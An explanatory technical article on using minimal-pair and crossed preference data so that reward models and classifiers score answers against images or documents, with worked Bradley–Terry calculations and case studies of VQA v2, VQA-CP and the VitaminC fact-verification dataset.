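# Minimal-pair preference data for reward models that must use evidence

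## Reward models, evidence and what a minimal pair can rule out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer a single number, higher for better answers. Developers train it on judgments about which of two answers is better. They then use its scores to train another model, usually a language model or an image generator, or to filter that model's output.

Many answers are impossible to judge by reading them alone. They have to be checked against evidence, meaning an image, document or passage. "Two dogs" may be right for one photograph but wrong for another, and a summary can be faithful to one version of an article but false about the revised version. Reward models for such tasks take both the evidence and the answer as input, but the usual training procedure doesn't guarantee that the evidence affects the score. The answer's wording often predicts the label well enough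 on its own, so the model can end up scoring the wording instead.

One proposed remedy is to train on minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples with one small difference that changes the correct label. Dataset builders can keep the text and change the evidence, or keep the evidence and edit the text slightly so that a right answer becomes wrong. The theoretical argument for using such pairs takes a few lines of algebra, and people tend to draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

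### How preference pairs train a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two candidates and a label marking the better one. The label may come from a human rater or from a known fact about correctness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer uses the same method and changes only the source of the labels.

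A reward model is usually a converted language model. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or word fragment) into one number. Reward models for images are built in much the same way. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) started from a model that handles both pictures and text and replaced the part that predicts the next word with a scoring layer. Their reward model takes a picture, a question and an answer, and returns a score.

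To connect scores with labels, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If two candidates have scores s1 and s2, the probability that the first one wins is

e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2).

Dividing top and bottom by e^s1 gives 1 / (1 + e^−(s1 − s2)). This is the sigmoid function, written σ, of the difference s1 − s2; it turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which comes to the same thing as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

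loss = −log σ(score of the better candidate − score of the worse one).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0, the model gives each response a probability of one half, and the loss is log 2 (natural log), about 0.69. At a margin of 2 the loss is 0.13, and at −2, where the model ranks the pair wrongly, it is 2.13. The slope of the loss has size 1 − σ(margin), so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no further effect on training.

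The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to both does not change it. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as a limit on what preference data can identify, since adding any function of the prompt to the reward does not change the probability of the data.

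In best-of-n sampling, a generator produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers also score datasets and keep the highest-scoring examples for training. A score that ignores the evidence harms all three uses. If "two dogs" outscores "three dogs" whatever the photo shows, best-of-n sampling selects "two dogs" over "three dogs" every time, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to answer "two dogs" for any photo.

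### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes an answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data from a different source (out-of-distribution data).

In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since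 the moons are smaller), and a person would choose shape only because they know what the task is for. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, cannot take this shortcut, so changing the network can help as well as changing the data.

Reward models can take a similar shortcut, as Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. The space of possible answers is enormous, so different training examples typically contain different pairs of answers. A model can therefore widen the margin on each pair, and so reduce the loss, by scoring the answers without using the prompt. The researchers tested a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by swapping each prompt in two of its training datasets for other prompts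 from the same dataset. The margins stayed centred on their original values.

Some of that is legitimate, since a garbled answer is worse than a fluent one under any prompt. But a margin that barely moves when the question changes cannot be measuring whether the answer fits the question. The same thing happens with images. Across three preference datasets, Li and colleagues found that removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average when the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

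### Two photos and two answers

Suppose one photo shows two dogs and another shows three. The question for both is "How many dogs are there?", and the candidate answers are "two dogs" and "three dogs". The question never changes, so the notation can omit it.

Any score that depends on a photo and an answer splits into three parts:

score = a(evidence) + b(text) + c(evidence, text).

Part a depends only on the photo. A sharp, well-lit photo might raise the score of every answer about it. Part b depends only on the answer, and could reflect its length, its confidence, or the fact that "two dogs" is usually right. Part c is the rest of the score, which depends on the combination of photo and answer. Any effect of checking the answer against the photo can appear only in c.

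The split comes from Hessel and Lee (2020), *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, who use it for classifiers of images and text. They run a trained model on every combination of text and image in a test set, including mismatched ones. The text part is the model's average output for each text over all the images, and the image part is its average output for each image over all the texts. Subtracting the overall mean avoids counting it twice. Other conventions would divide the output differently, but the comparisons below come out the same under all of them.

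Hessel and Lee call a model additive if its c is zero, which makes it equivalent to a text-only model and an image-only model with their outputs summed. They built an artificial task in which the label depends on whether two hidden vectors, one supplying the "text" and the other the "image", point in broadly the same direction. An additive linear model got 52.8% right, where guessing gets 50%. A small neural network that could combine its inputs got 99.0%, but only 53.8% once they removed its interaction part. The ability to combine inputs doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it, though. On many of the seven real image-and-text tasks they examined, removing the interaction part from powerful models lowered performance little or not at all.

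A same-evidence pair uses one photo and two answers. For the photo of two dogs, "two dogs" should score higher than "three dogs". A same-text pair uses one answer and two photos. The answer "two dogs" should score higher with the photo of two dogs than with the photo of three. A crossed set yields four pairs from both photos and both answers, where each answer is right for one photo and wrong for the other. In the table, a2 and a3 are the evidence parts for the photos of two and three dogs, b2 and b3 are the text parts for the two answers, and c23 is the interaction part for the photo of two dogs with the answer "three dogs".

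| What stays fixed | What should win | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of two dogs | "two dogs" over "three dogs" | (b2 − b3) + (c22 − c23) |
| Photo of three dogs | "three dogs" over "two dogs" | (b3 − b2) + (c33 − c32) |
| Answer "two dogs" | photo of two over photo of three | (a2 − a3) + (c22 − c32) |
| Answer "three dogs" | photo of three over photo of two | (a3 − a2) + (c33 − c23) |

Both candidates in a same-evidence pair have the same a, so it cancels. The term b cancels in a same-text pair for the same reason. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the result for a in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, for pairs of one true and one false description of an image.

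A single pair leaves a way out. The text-only scorer that always prefers "two dogs" gets the first row of the table right, and a scorer that happens to like the photo of two dogs gets the third row right without reading the answer. The crossed set closes both. Set c to zero, and the margins in the first two rows become b2 − b3 and b3 − b2. One is the negative of the other, so they cannot both be positive. The last two rows have the same problem with a. Adding the first two margins makes b disappear and leaves

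c22 − c23 + c33 − c32,

and adding the last two gives exactly the same expression. A scorer that ranks both same-evidence pairs correctly, or both same-text pairs, must therefore have a c that favours the matching combinations.

The text-only scorer fails on minimal pairs because each answer is preferred once and rejected once. Ordinary preference data also compare answers given the same evidence, but the worse answer to one prompt is rarely the better answer to another, so these data still allow the shortcut that Mao and colleagues describe.

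The term *a* cancels in same-evidence pairs, so training on them leaves it free to take any value, but it still affects comparisons of scores across photos. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect for text prompts. They pooled responses to many prompts from HelpSteer, where people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that each reward model scored highest. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking within any prompt, but it lowered the mean helpfulness of the kept set by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six open reward models in their main comparison.

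In one training experiment, a model with no signal about prompt averages ranked slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly than a model with that signal (76.1% against 75.3%), but selected a worse set. A dog scorer could therefore rank the answers to each photo perfectly and yet, when used to filter answers across thousands of photos, keep wrong answers about photos where *a* is high ahead of right answers about photos where *a* is low. Same-text pairs do constrain *a*, because they compare scores across photos.

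### Working the numbers

Suppose the ordinary training pairs all set "two dogs" against "three dogs", and that "two dogs" is right in 80% of them. A text-only scorer has one quantity to choose, the margin m = b2 − b3, and it applies that margin to every photo. Its mean loss is

0.8 × log(1 + e^−m) + 0.2 × log(1 + e^m).

The mean loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.8, which makes m equal to log 4, about 1.39. The loss is then 0.22 on the pairs the scorer gets right and 1.61 on those it gets wrong, for a mean of about 0.50. During training, the mean loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50 and accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, even though the scorer never uses the photos.

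On a crossed set the same scorer gets one same-evidence pair right and the other wrong, for 50% accuracy and a mean loss of 0.92. That loss is higher than the log 2, about 0.69, it would get by scoring every pair as a tie. Training on crossed sets can lower the loss to log 2 but no further. If p stands for σ(m), the mean loss over the two pairs is −½ log(p(1 − p)), and p(1 − p) is at most ¼, which it reaches at p = ½. On the same-text pairs a text-only scorer always produces a tie, so its loss on each is log 2. The same lower bound applies to an evidence-only scorer, with the two kinds of pair exchanged, and to any sum of a text-only and an evidence-only score.

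A stricter measure is pair consistency, the share of minimal pairs or sets on which a model gets every member right. A text-only scorer gets 0% on this measure, while independent coin tosses on the two same-evidence pairs would get 25%.

The next table adds an interaction part to the text-only scorer. The bonus is added to c when the answer and photo match and subtracted when they do not. The crossed-set columns cover the two same-evidence pairs.

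| Scorer | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary loss | Crossed accuracy | Crossed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, all margins 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Text only, m = 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Same, with a bonus of 0.5 | 80% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Same, with a bonus of 1 | 100% | 0.11 | 100% | 0.23 |

The scorer with a bonus of 0.5 uses the photo, but too weakly to overcome its preference for "two dogs", so it still gets the photo of three wrong. Its accuracy on the crossed set is the same as that of a scorer without access to the photos. But its loss, 0.50, is lower than any scorer can reach without c. Accuracy on crossed sets can therefore miss partial use of evidence, and it makes sense to report the loss or the margins as well.

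An early shortcut slows the learning of c because it reduces the average slope of the loss. Before training, every margin is 0 and every pair pushes c towards the right combination with a force of 0.5. Once the text-only scorer has settled at m = 1.39, the force is 0.2 on the pairs it gets right and 0.8 on those it gets wrong, which averages 0.32 when weighted by how common they are. If "two dogs" were right 99% of the time, the average force would drop to 0.02 and the loss to 0.06, leaving very little training signal for learning to count. On a crossed set the two kinds of pair are equally common, so the average force stays at 0.5 whatever m is, and the text shortcut no longer weakens the training signal.

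Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that if two features of the data always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects, and that if the features are strongly but imperfectly correlated, separating their effects takes large amounts of data. In ordinary dog pairs, "says two" and "is right" mostly go together. A crossed set adds the missing combinations, responses that say two and are wrong and responses that don't say two and are right, in equal numbers.

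### Where the argument stops

All of this rules out only text-only scorers, evidence-only scorers and sums of the two, and only on the crossed pairs. A scorer that is not ruled out has some c that favours the matching combinations, but it isn't necessarily counting dogs.

The simplest alternative is memorization. A large network can store which answer went with which training photo, and a c that does this can satisfy the training loss. Crossed sets built from unseen photos will detect this memorization.

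Shortcuts that combine evidence and text are harder to catch. Suppose the photo of three dogs shows a park and the photo of two shows a sofa. The rule "grass goes with 'three dogs'" belongs to c, and it gets all four pairs right. The algebra requires only the crossing, so it holds even for two photos with nothing else in common. Using similar photos leaves fewer rules of this kind available, but it doesn't remove them all. Even if an editor pastes a third dog into the first photo, a reward model could still match "three dogs" to the photo with more fur-coloured pixels or to the one with traces of editing.

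In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for such rules in VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs that had been balanced to discourage guessing from the question alone. They reduced each training example to the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. Then they searched for small combinations of words and objects that predict an answer. They found about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which use both words and objects. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched. It fails on a question about the sport field in the background, where the answer is "soccer" even though the image contains a racket.

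Trained models appear to rely on rules like these. UpDown, a standard model of the time, answered 63.5% of all validation questions correctly but only 33.9% of those on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. Some of that gap may exist because the latter questions are harder. Stronger evidence is that some rules, all of them combining words and objects, made the same predictions as UpDown on every validation example they covered, including those the rules got wrong.

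A reward model can also learn the shortcut from the rest of the training mix, since crossed sets normally supplement ordinary preference data. Suppose they supply a quarter of the pairs, close to the share of one-image pairs in the mixture that Su and colleagues used. "Two dogs" is then right in 72.5% of all pairs, and a text-only scorer can still reach a loss of 0.59, so the shortcut still helps, though less than before.

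The problem is worse if the crossed texts also have a recognisable style because a template produced them. A text-only scorer can then score "two dogs" higher in ordinary prose but not in templated sentences, which brings the loss down to 0.55. Similarly, a model with a working c could use the photo only when the text looks templated and rely on wording otherwise. It would do well on held-out crossed sets in the same style but no better than before on ordinary answers.

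The loss constrains c only at the combinations of evidence and text that occur in training, so it does not constrain how c responds to differences that the crossed sets never vary. A scorer that has learned to tell two dogs from three by counting them may still give "the brown dog is on the left" the same score for a photo and its mirror image. Nothing in the algebra connects number with position, or a changed count in a photo with a changed date in a document.

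## VQA v2: one question, two similar images, two answers

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about a photograph. Models were scoring well on the original VQA dataset while making little use of the photos, so Goyal, Khot and colleagues built VQA v2 (*Making the V in VQA Matter*, 2016), in which most questions come with two similar photos that have different answers. The 2017 VQA Challenge, a competition for VQA models, used the new dataset.

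A question with its two photos and two answers forms a crossed set like the one with the dogs. The models were classifiers rather than reward models. They picked an answer from a list of the 1,000 to 3,000 most common ones, so their results bear only indirectly on scoring.

### Guessing from the question

The original dataset had 614,000 questions about 204,000 photos, with ten human answers to each question. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". A program could score 87% on questions that began "Do you see a" by always answering "yes", without using the rest of the question or the photo.

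Some of this comes from people writing the questions while looking at the photo, so they asked about a clock tower mainly when there was one. This can also make "no" the more likely answer. In a clipart dataset that Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) describe in *Yin and Yang*, answering "no" to all 22 questions that began "are there leaves on" scored 98%, because people tend to ask about leaves when the tree has none.

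Each question needs a second image that gives it a different answer, because making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would still let a model guess from the question's wording. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions that began "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that began "Is the man standing". A dataset could contain both groups and still have as many yeses as noes overall. A model that always answered "yes" would then drop to 50%, but a model that read only the first few words would still get 98% and 69% on these two groups.

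### Editing clipart

Zhang and colleagues had already tried this on a smaller scale, with yes/no questions about clipart scenes. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to change each scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. They asked workers to try changing expressions and poses first, then moving objects, and only then adding or removing them.

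Workers could not flip the answer for 2,137 of the 17,760 scenes (12%). For example, the clipart library had no rain, so the answer to "Is it raining?" stayed "no". Another 14.6% of the examples in the new test set had no usable partner because the majority answer of ten annotators did not match the answer the scene's creator intended.

The researchers then trained the same model on the original data and on a balanced set of about the same size. With the balanced set, pair consistency rose from 9.8% to 34.7%. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 74.7% on the balanced test set but fell from 79.2% to 72.8% on the original one. A model that stops guessing loses points where the guess is usually right. But the 79.2% was weak evidence that the model used the images, since a blind baseline given only the question scored 78.9% on the same test.

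### Finding a second photo

Workers could not rearrange real photographs in this way, so Goyal and colleagues had them search for a suitable photo instead. The procedure had three steps:

1. An image-recognition network called VGGNet converted every photo into a list of numbers, and a program found the 24 photos whose numbers were closest to those of the original.
2. A Mechanical Turk worker saw these 24 photos with the question and the original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if there is a woman in the photo. If no photo qualified, the worker chose "not possible".
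3. Ten new workers answered the question for the chosen photo, and their most common answer became the correct one.

This produced about 479,000 new pairs of a photo and a question: 195,000 for training, 93,000 for validation and 191,000 for testing. With the originals and some extra test items, the dataset grew to about 1.1 million pairs. Workers went through 24 photos for each of the 614,000 questions, and the second photos needed about 4.8 million new answers.

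Workers chose "not possible" for 135,000 questions, or 22%. For about 9%, the most common answer was the same for both photos, either because annotators disagreed or because the first worker had made a mistake. About seven in ten of the original questions therefore got a second photo that changed the answer.

The two photos are also less alike than two versions of a clipart scene. Zhang and colleagues had warned that real photos would differ more coarsely, and that models would pick up these differences more easily. Coarser differences also allow more shortcuts that combine image and text, like the rule that matched grass with "three dogs".

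### The questions that drop out

Goyal and colleagues found two common reasons for "not possible". Some questions were about a small object, and because the search matched photos on overall appearance, the neighbours often didn't contain it. Others were about something that rarely varies, such as the colour of a banana, and none of the 24 photos showed a banana that wasn't yellow. Showing workers more photos would have helped with some of these, at a higher cost, but the source collection may not contain any photo for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes".

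The 135,000 questions stayed in the dataset with only one photo each. The gap is systematic, because the more reliable a guess is, the harder it is to find a photo that contradicts it. A model can learn from VQA v2 that bananas are yellow, and few if any training examples will penalise it for answering without using the photo.

Dancette and colleagues found a similar case. The words "what", "color", "is" and "snow" occur together in 95 training questions, and the answer is "white" for 90.6% of them. A rule that predicts "white" from these words fails on a question about the colour of a snow suit, which is pink. They found about 50,000 rules in VQA v2 that use only words from the question.

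Preference pairs made from VQA v2 would have the same gap. A reward model is most useful when an answer is plausible and usually right but wrong for this particular image, and the collection method finds the fewest examples of such cases.

### What the models gained

Goyal and colleagues tested three published models and a blind baseline. The models were MCB, which had won the 2016 challenge; HieCoAtt, which learns which parts of the photo and the question to focus on; and d-LSTM, a simpler model released with the original dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Old" is the original dataset, "new" is VQA v2, and "new, half" is a subset of VQA v2 about the size of the old training set.

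| Model | Train old, test old | Train old, test new | Train new (half), test new | Train new (full), test new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| d-LSTM | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

The first two columns show the same trained models' scores on two tests. Every model scored between 6 and 7 points lower on the new test, so all of them had been relying on guesses that were less often correct once the second photos were added.

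The second and third columns use about the same amount of training data, but the data in the third are balanced. MCB improved from 54.2% to 56.1%, and the other two models that see the photo gained 1.6 or 1.7 points. The blind baseline gained only 0.1. This is the best evidence in the table that balanced training made models use the photos more, because better guessing from the question would have helped the blind baseline too. But the gains are small, and MCB's came entirely from yes/no questions (70.4% to 74.9%) and number questions (31.6% to 34.7%). Its accuracy on all other questions fell slightly, from 47.9% to 47.4%.

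Doubling the balanced training set raised accuracy more than balancing it had. MCB gained another 3.1 points, reaching 59.1%, and even the blind baseline gained 1.5. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the models had had too little training data. They did not train on an equally large unbalanced dataset, so their results don't show whether 195,000 ordinary new examples would have helped as much as 195,000 second photos.

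*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), which describes the model that won the 2017 challenge, gives a rough indication. Adding 485,000 ordinary questions from the Visual Genome dataset raised the model's accuracy by only 0.7 points. But the model was already training on all of VQA v2, and extra data usually helps less when there is already plenty.

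### Why the blind baseline still scores 43%

Like the text-only scorer with the dogs, a blind model can get only one answer in a pair right when the answers differ. The validation set contains about 121,000 original questions and 93,000 second photos, so a blind model that guessed perfectly would get one answer right for each original question, or 121,000 out of 214,000 (57%). It could score higher because some pairs have the same answer for both photos, and because an answer given by one or two of the ten annotators gets part marks (three or more get full marks). A score of 43% is high compared with the most a blind model could score.

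*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports the blind baseline's accuracy by question type. The second photos lowered accuracy mainly on yes/no questions, from 79.1% on the old dataset to 68.0% on VQA v2. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 31.0% on number questions and from 28.8% to 27.2% on all others.

This is likely because a yes/no question has only one other answer. If the answer for the first photo is "yes", the answer for the second must be "no", so guessing is right exactly half the time. For "What color is the plate?", the second photo can show any other colour. When the first plate is red or blue, workers will often pick a photo of a white one, so "white" remains a good guess. Overall, answers still became more varied, and their entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread), averaged over question types, rose by 56%.

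### Both answers right

HieCoAtt looks worse on pair consistency than on ordinary accuracy. It got both answers right for 13.5% of pairs after training on the old data and for 17.7% after training on balanced data. The share of pairs for which it gave the same answer to both photos fell from 59.9% to 49.4%. Goyal and colleagues don't specify whether this comparison used the half-size or the full balanced set, so part of the 4.2-point gain may come from having more data.

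Later models did better. The 2017 winner got 34.7% of pairs right, with an ordinary accuracy of 63.2%. *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reached 37.2% and 65.1%. A good part of the improvement came from how the models represented images. When Teney and colleagues replaced features from a regular grid over the photo with features centred on detected objects, the share of pairs right rose from 29.5% to 34.7%, a bigger gain than HieCoAtt made from balanced data. A model cannot learn to detect a difference between two photos if its input does not capture that difference, however the training labels are arranged.

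Teney and colleagues also tried keeping both members of a pair in the same mini-batch, the small group of examples that a model processes before each update. They hoped this would help the model learn from the differences between the photos. Ordinary accuracy did not change, and pair consistency rose by about half a point in one comparison and a tenth of a point in another.

### Changing the priors

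The training and test questions in VQA v2 still come from the same source, so any guess that works in training tends to work on the test too. Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data to see what happens when it doesn't. Their benchmark, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), has one version made from the original dataset and one from VQA v2.

They first grouped the examples by the question's opening words and its answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go in the same group if both answers are "white", but if the dog is black, its question goes in a different group. Each group then went entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. Nearly all the words and answers in the test set still appeared somewhere in training, and the photos came from the same collection. A model that can recognise red should therefore be able to answer correctly even if "red" was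 never the answer to that type of question in training.

MCB's accuracy fell from 59.7% on the normal split to 36.3% on the version made from VQA v2, and the blind baseline's fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. On the version made from the original dataset, MCB's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 34.4%, only slightly below its result on the VQA v2 version.

VQA-CP can't show that the second photos achieved almost nothing, because the two photos for a question can land on opposite sides of its split. They have different answers and so belong to different groups. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, point out that this construction breaks the balance designed into VQA v2. The models in the VQA-CP experiment therefore trained on lopsided data again. Their collapse shows how readily they learn a prior when the training data contain one, but not how much they would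 rely on priors after training on intact pairs.

Another weakness of VQA-CP is that, within each question type, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa. Teney, Kafle and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the photo and guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training for that type of question. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, higher than any published method they compared it with, but almost zero on other questions. A higher overall score on VQA-CP is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image, unless the gain extends to those other questions.

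In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) argue that ordinary training wastes information by shuffling examples and treating each one separately. They add a second loss that pushes the network to be most sensitive to changes in the direction of the difference between the two inputs in a pair. For VQA, they made the pairs by masking the relevant parts of a photo. Compared with using the masked examples as ordinary training data, the extra loss raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 46.0% to 46.8%. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on yes/no questions and fell by 0.1 points on questions outside the yes/no and number categories.

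### Transfer to other datasets

A more natural test is to train a model on VQA v2 and then test it on questions from another dataset. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* with two models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, that were pretrained on millions of captioned images. They fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets and tested it on all four. The datasets were VQA v2, Visual Genome, GQA (questions generated from templates) and VizWiz (questions that blind and partially sighted people asked about their own photos).

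Models trained on VQA v2 transferred best. On each of the other three datasets, they came closest to the accuracy of the model trained on that dataset. Dataset size alone does not explain this, since Visual Genome is larger. But every model lost accuracy on datasets it had not trained on, and even the smallest loss, for ALBEF going from VQA v2 to Visual Genome, was 5.3 points. Some of the loss occurred because the automatic scoring rejects correct answers with unexpected wording. When people judged the answers instead, the losses were smaller but did not disappear. Both models are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy today's systems would lose.

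VQA v2's advantage may come from its diversity rather than its second photos. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues suspect that it is the most diverse of the four datasets, but they did not include a model trained on the original, unbalanced VQA data, which would separate the two explanations. In their error analysis, they also found that ViLBERT, after training on VQA v2, still made a familiar error, answering "2" to many Visual Genome questions when the right answer was "1".

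## VitaminC: one claim checked against two versions of a source

Fact verification means deciding whether a text supports a claim, refutes it, or contains too little information to settle it. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset for this task that works much like VQA v2. It pairs the same claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. The models are again classifiers, but their task is closer to a reward model's because they judge a text that someone else wrote.

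### Judging claims without the evidence

Most earlier work used FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims checked against Wikipedia (*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, 2018). According to the original dataset paper, *FEVER* (2018), annotators read a random Wikipedia sentence, wrote a claim containing one piece of information from it, and then wrote altered versions of the claim, some of which were no longer true.

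Negating a true sentence is an easy way to make it false. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims, and 88% of the occurrences of "failed to", were in refuted claims. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims alone, and it got 61.7% of the labels right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the leading system in the FEVER competition, used the evidence and scored only about 8 points higher.

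A pretrained model might also recognise a false claim because it knows the facts. To estimate how much this helped, the researchers trained an older claim-only model twice. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones, so most of its advantage over guessing came from the wording of the claims.

Stronger models did use the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.5% without the evidence and 88.9% with it. But on claims that were either supported or refuted, it scored 79.1% without the evidence and 92.2% with it. A model can therefore score high on FEVER while ignoring the evidence for most claims.

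### The symmetric test set

Schuster, Shah and colleagues then built a test on which a claim-only model can do no better than guess. They took 239 claim-evidence pairs from FEVER and wrote a contrary claim and a contrary evidence sentence for each. One original claim is "Aristotle spent time in Athens", with a sentence about his years at Plato's Academy. The new claim is "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and in the new sentence he misses his chance to join the Academy and never goes there. Matching each claim with each sentence gives four pairs per set, or 956 in total.

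NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

The researchers considered a large training set of this kind too expensive, so they instead gave more weight to FEVER examples in which a give-away phrase appeared with an unexpected label. BERT gained 3.3 points on the new pairs but lost 1.6 on FEVER. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) tried a different method, in which a weak model learns the shortcuts so that the main model is less likely to learn them. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on the symmetric test but fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on FEVER.

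### From Wikipedia edits to crossed sets

VitaminC made a large training set practical by using sentences that Wikipedia's editors had already rewritten. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay collected the 5,000 most-viewed English articles, the articles those referred to, every article used in FEVER, and articles about COVID-19. They took up to 500 recent revisions of each article, about 200 million in total.

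Many edits only correct grammar, change formatting or rephrase a sentence. A BERT classifier, trained on a small set of labelled edits, picked out the sentences most likely to contain a factual change. Annotators examined 304,671 of them and found a factual change in 107,056, or 35%. Seventy native English speakers then wrote two claims for each of these edits where possible. The old sentence had to support one claim and refute the other, and the new sentence had to do the reverse.

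One edit updated the sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, and their share of the company's worldwide sales from 66.8% to 65.4%. The two claims form a crossed set:

| Claim | Old sentence (4.7 million, 66.8%) | New sentence (5.264 million, 65.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prius sold less than 5 million units, over 65.5% of worldwide sales | Supports | Refutes |
| Prius sold more than 5 million units, less than 65.5% of worldwide sales | Refutes | Supports |

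The real edits produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs, about three per edit, so many edits did not yield a full set of four. If an edit only added or removed information, the writers wrote only one claim, which was paired with both versions of the sentence. A model that sees only the claim can't tell these two pairs apart, but a model that sees only the evidence sometimes can. For example, when an edit adds a fact, the rule "the longer sentence supports the claim" gets both pairs right.

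Real edits also limit the subject matter to facts that change or that people get wrong. In a sample of 100 claims, 48% were about quantities, and about 15% of all claims concerned COVID-19. VQA v2 had a similar gap because its builders could not find photos of bananas that weren't yellow. Inventing a sentence is easier than finding such a photo, so annotators added 163,180 pairs to VitaminC. They used the symmetric test set's method, rewriting FEVER's evidence to support false claims and refute true ones.

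### Why writers avoided the source's words

A claim-only classifier trained on the real edits scored 50%, the same as always answering "supports". Pairing each claim with both versions of the source removed the phrases in the claims that gave away the label, but it doesn't prevent a model from relying on superficial comparisons between the claim and the evidence.

The simplest such rule is to count shared words. If the claims had been "Prius sold 4.7 million units" and "Prius sold 5.264 million units", a program could have classified all four pairs by checking whether the claim's figure appeared in the sentence.

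The annotators were therefore told to avoid copying exact phrases and values where possible. The figure in "less than 5 million" appears in neither sentence, so a model has to compare the numbers. The rule mostly worked, though supporting sentences still shared slightly more two-word sequences with their claims than refuting sentences did, a gap similar to the one in FEVER.

### What training on VitaminC changed

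Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained two sizes of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on different mixtures of data. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last column. Competitors wrote the "adversarial claims" to defeat models trained on FEVER. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. "Flipped" is the share of FEVER claims for which the model's verdict changed when it saw a contrasting sentence.

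| Model | Training data | FEVER | Real edits | Adversarial claims | ANLI | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | FEVER | 95.1 | 54.8 | 62.0 | 32.9 | 55.5 |
| Small | FEVER + VitaminC | 94.2 | 86.3 | 68.8 | 38.5 | 85.9 |
| Large | FEVER | 96.5 | 58.6 | 72.6 | 36.0 | 64.6 |
| Large | FEVER + MNLI | 96.8 | 61.2 | 70.0 | 37.7 | 70.4 |
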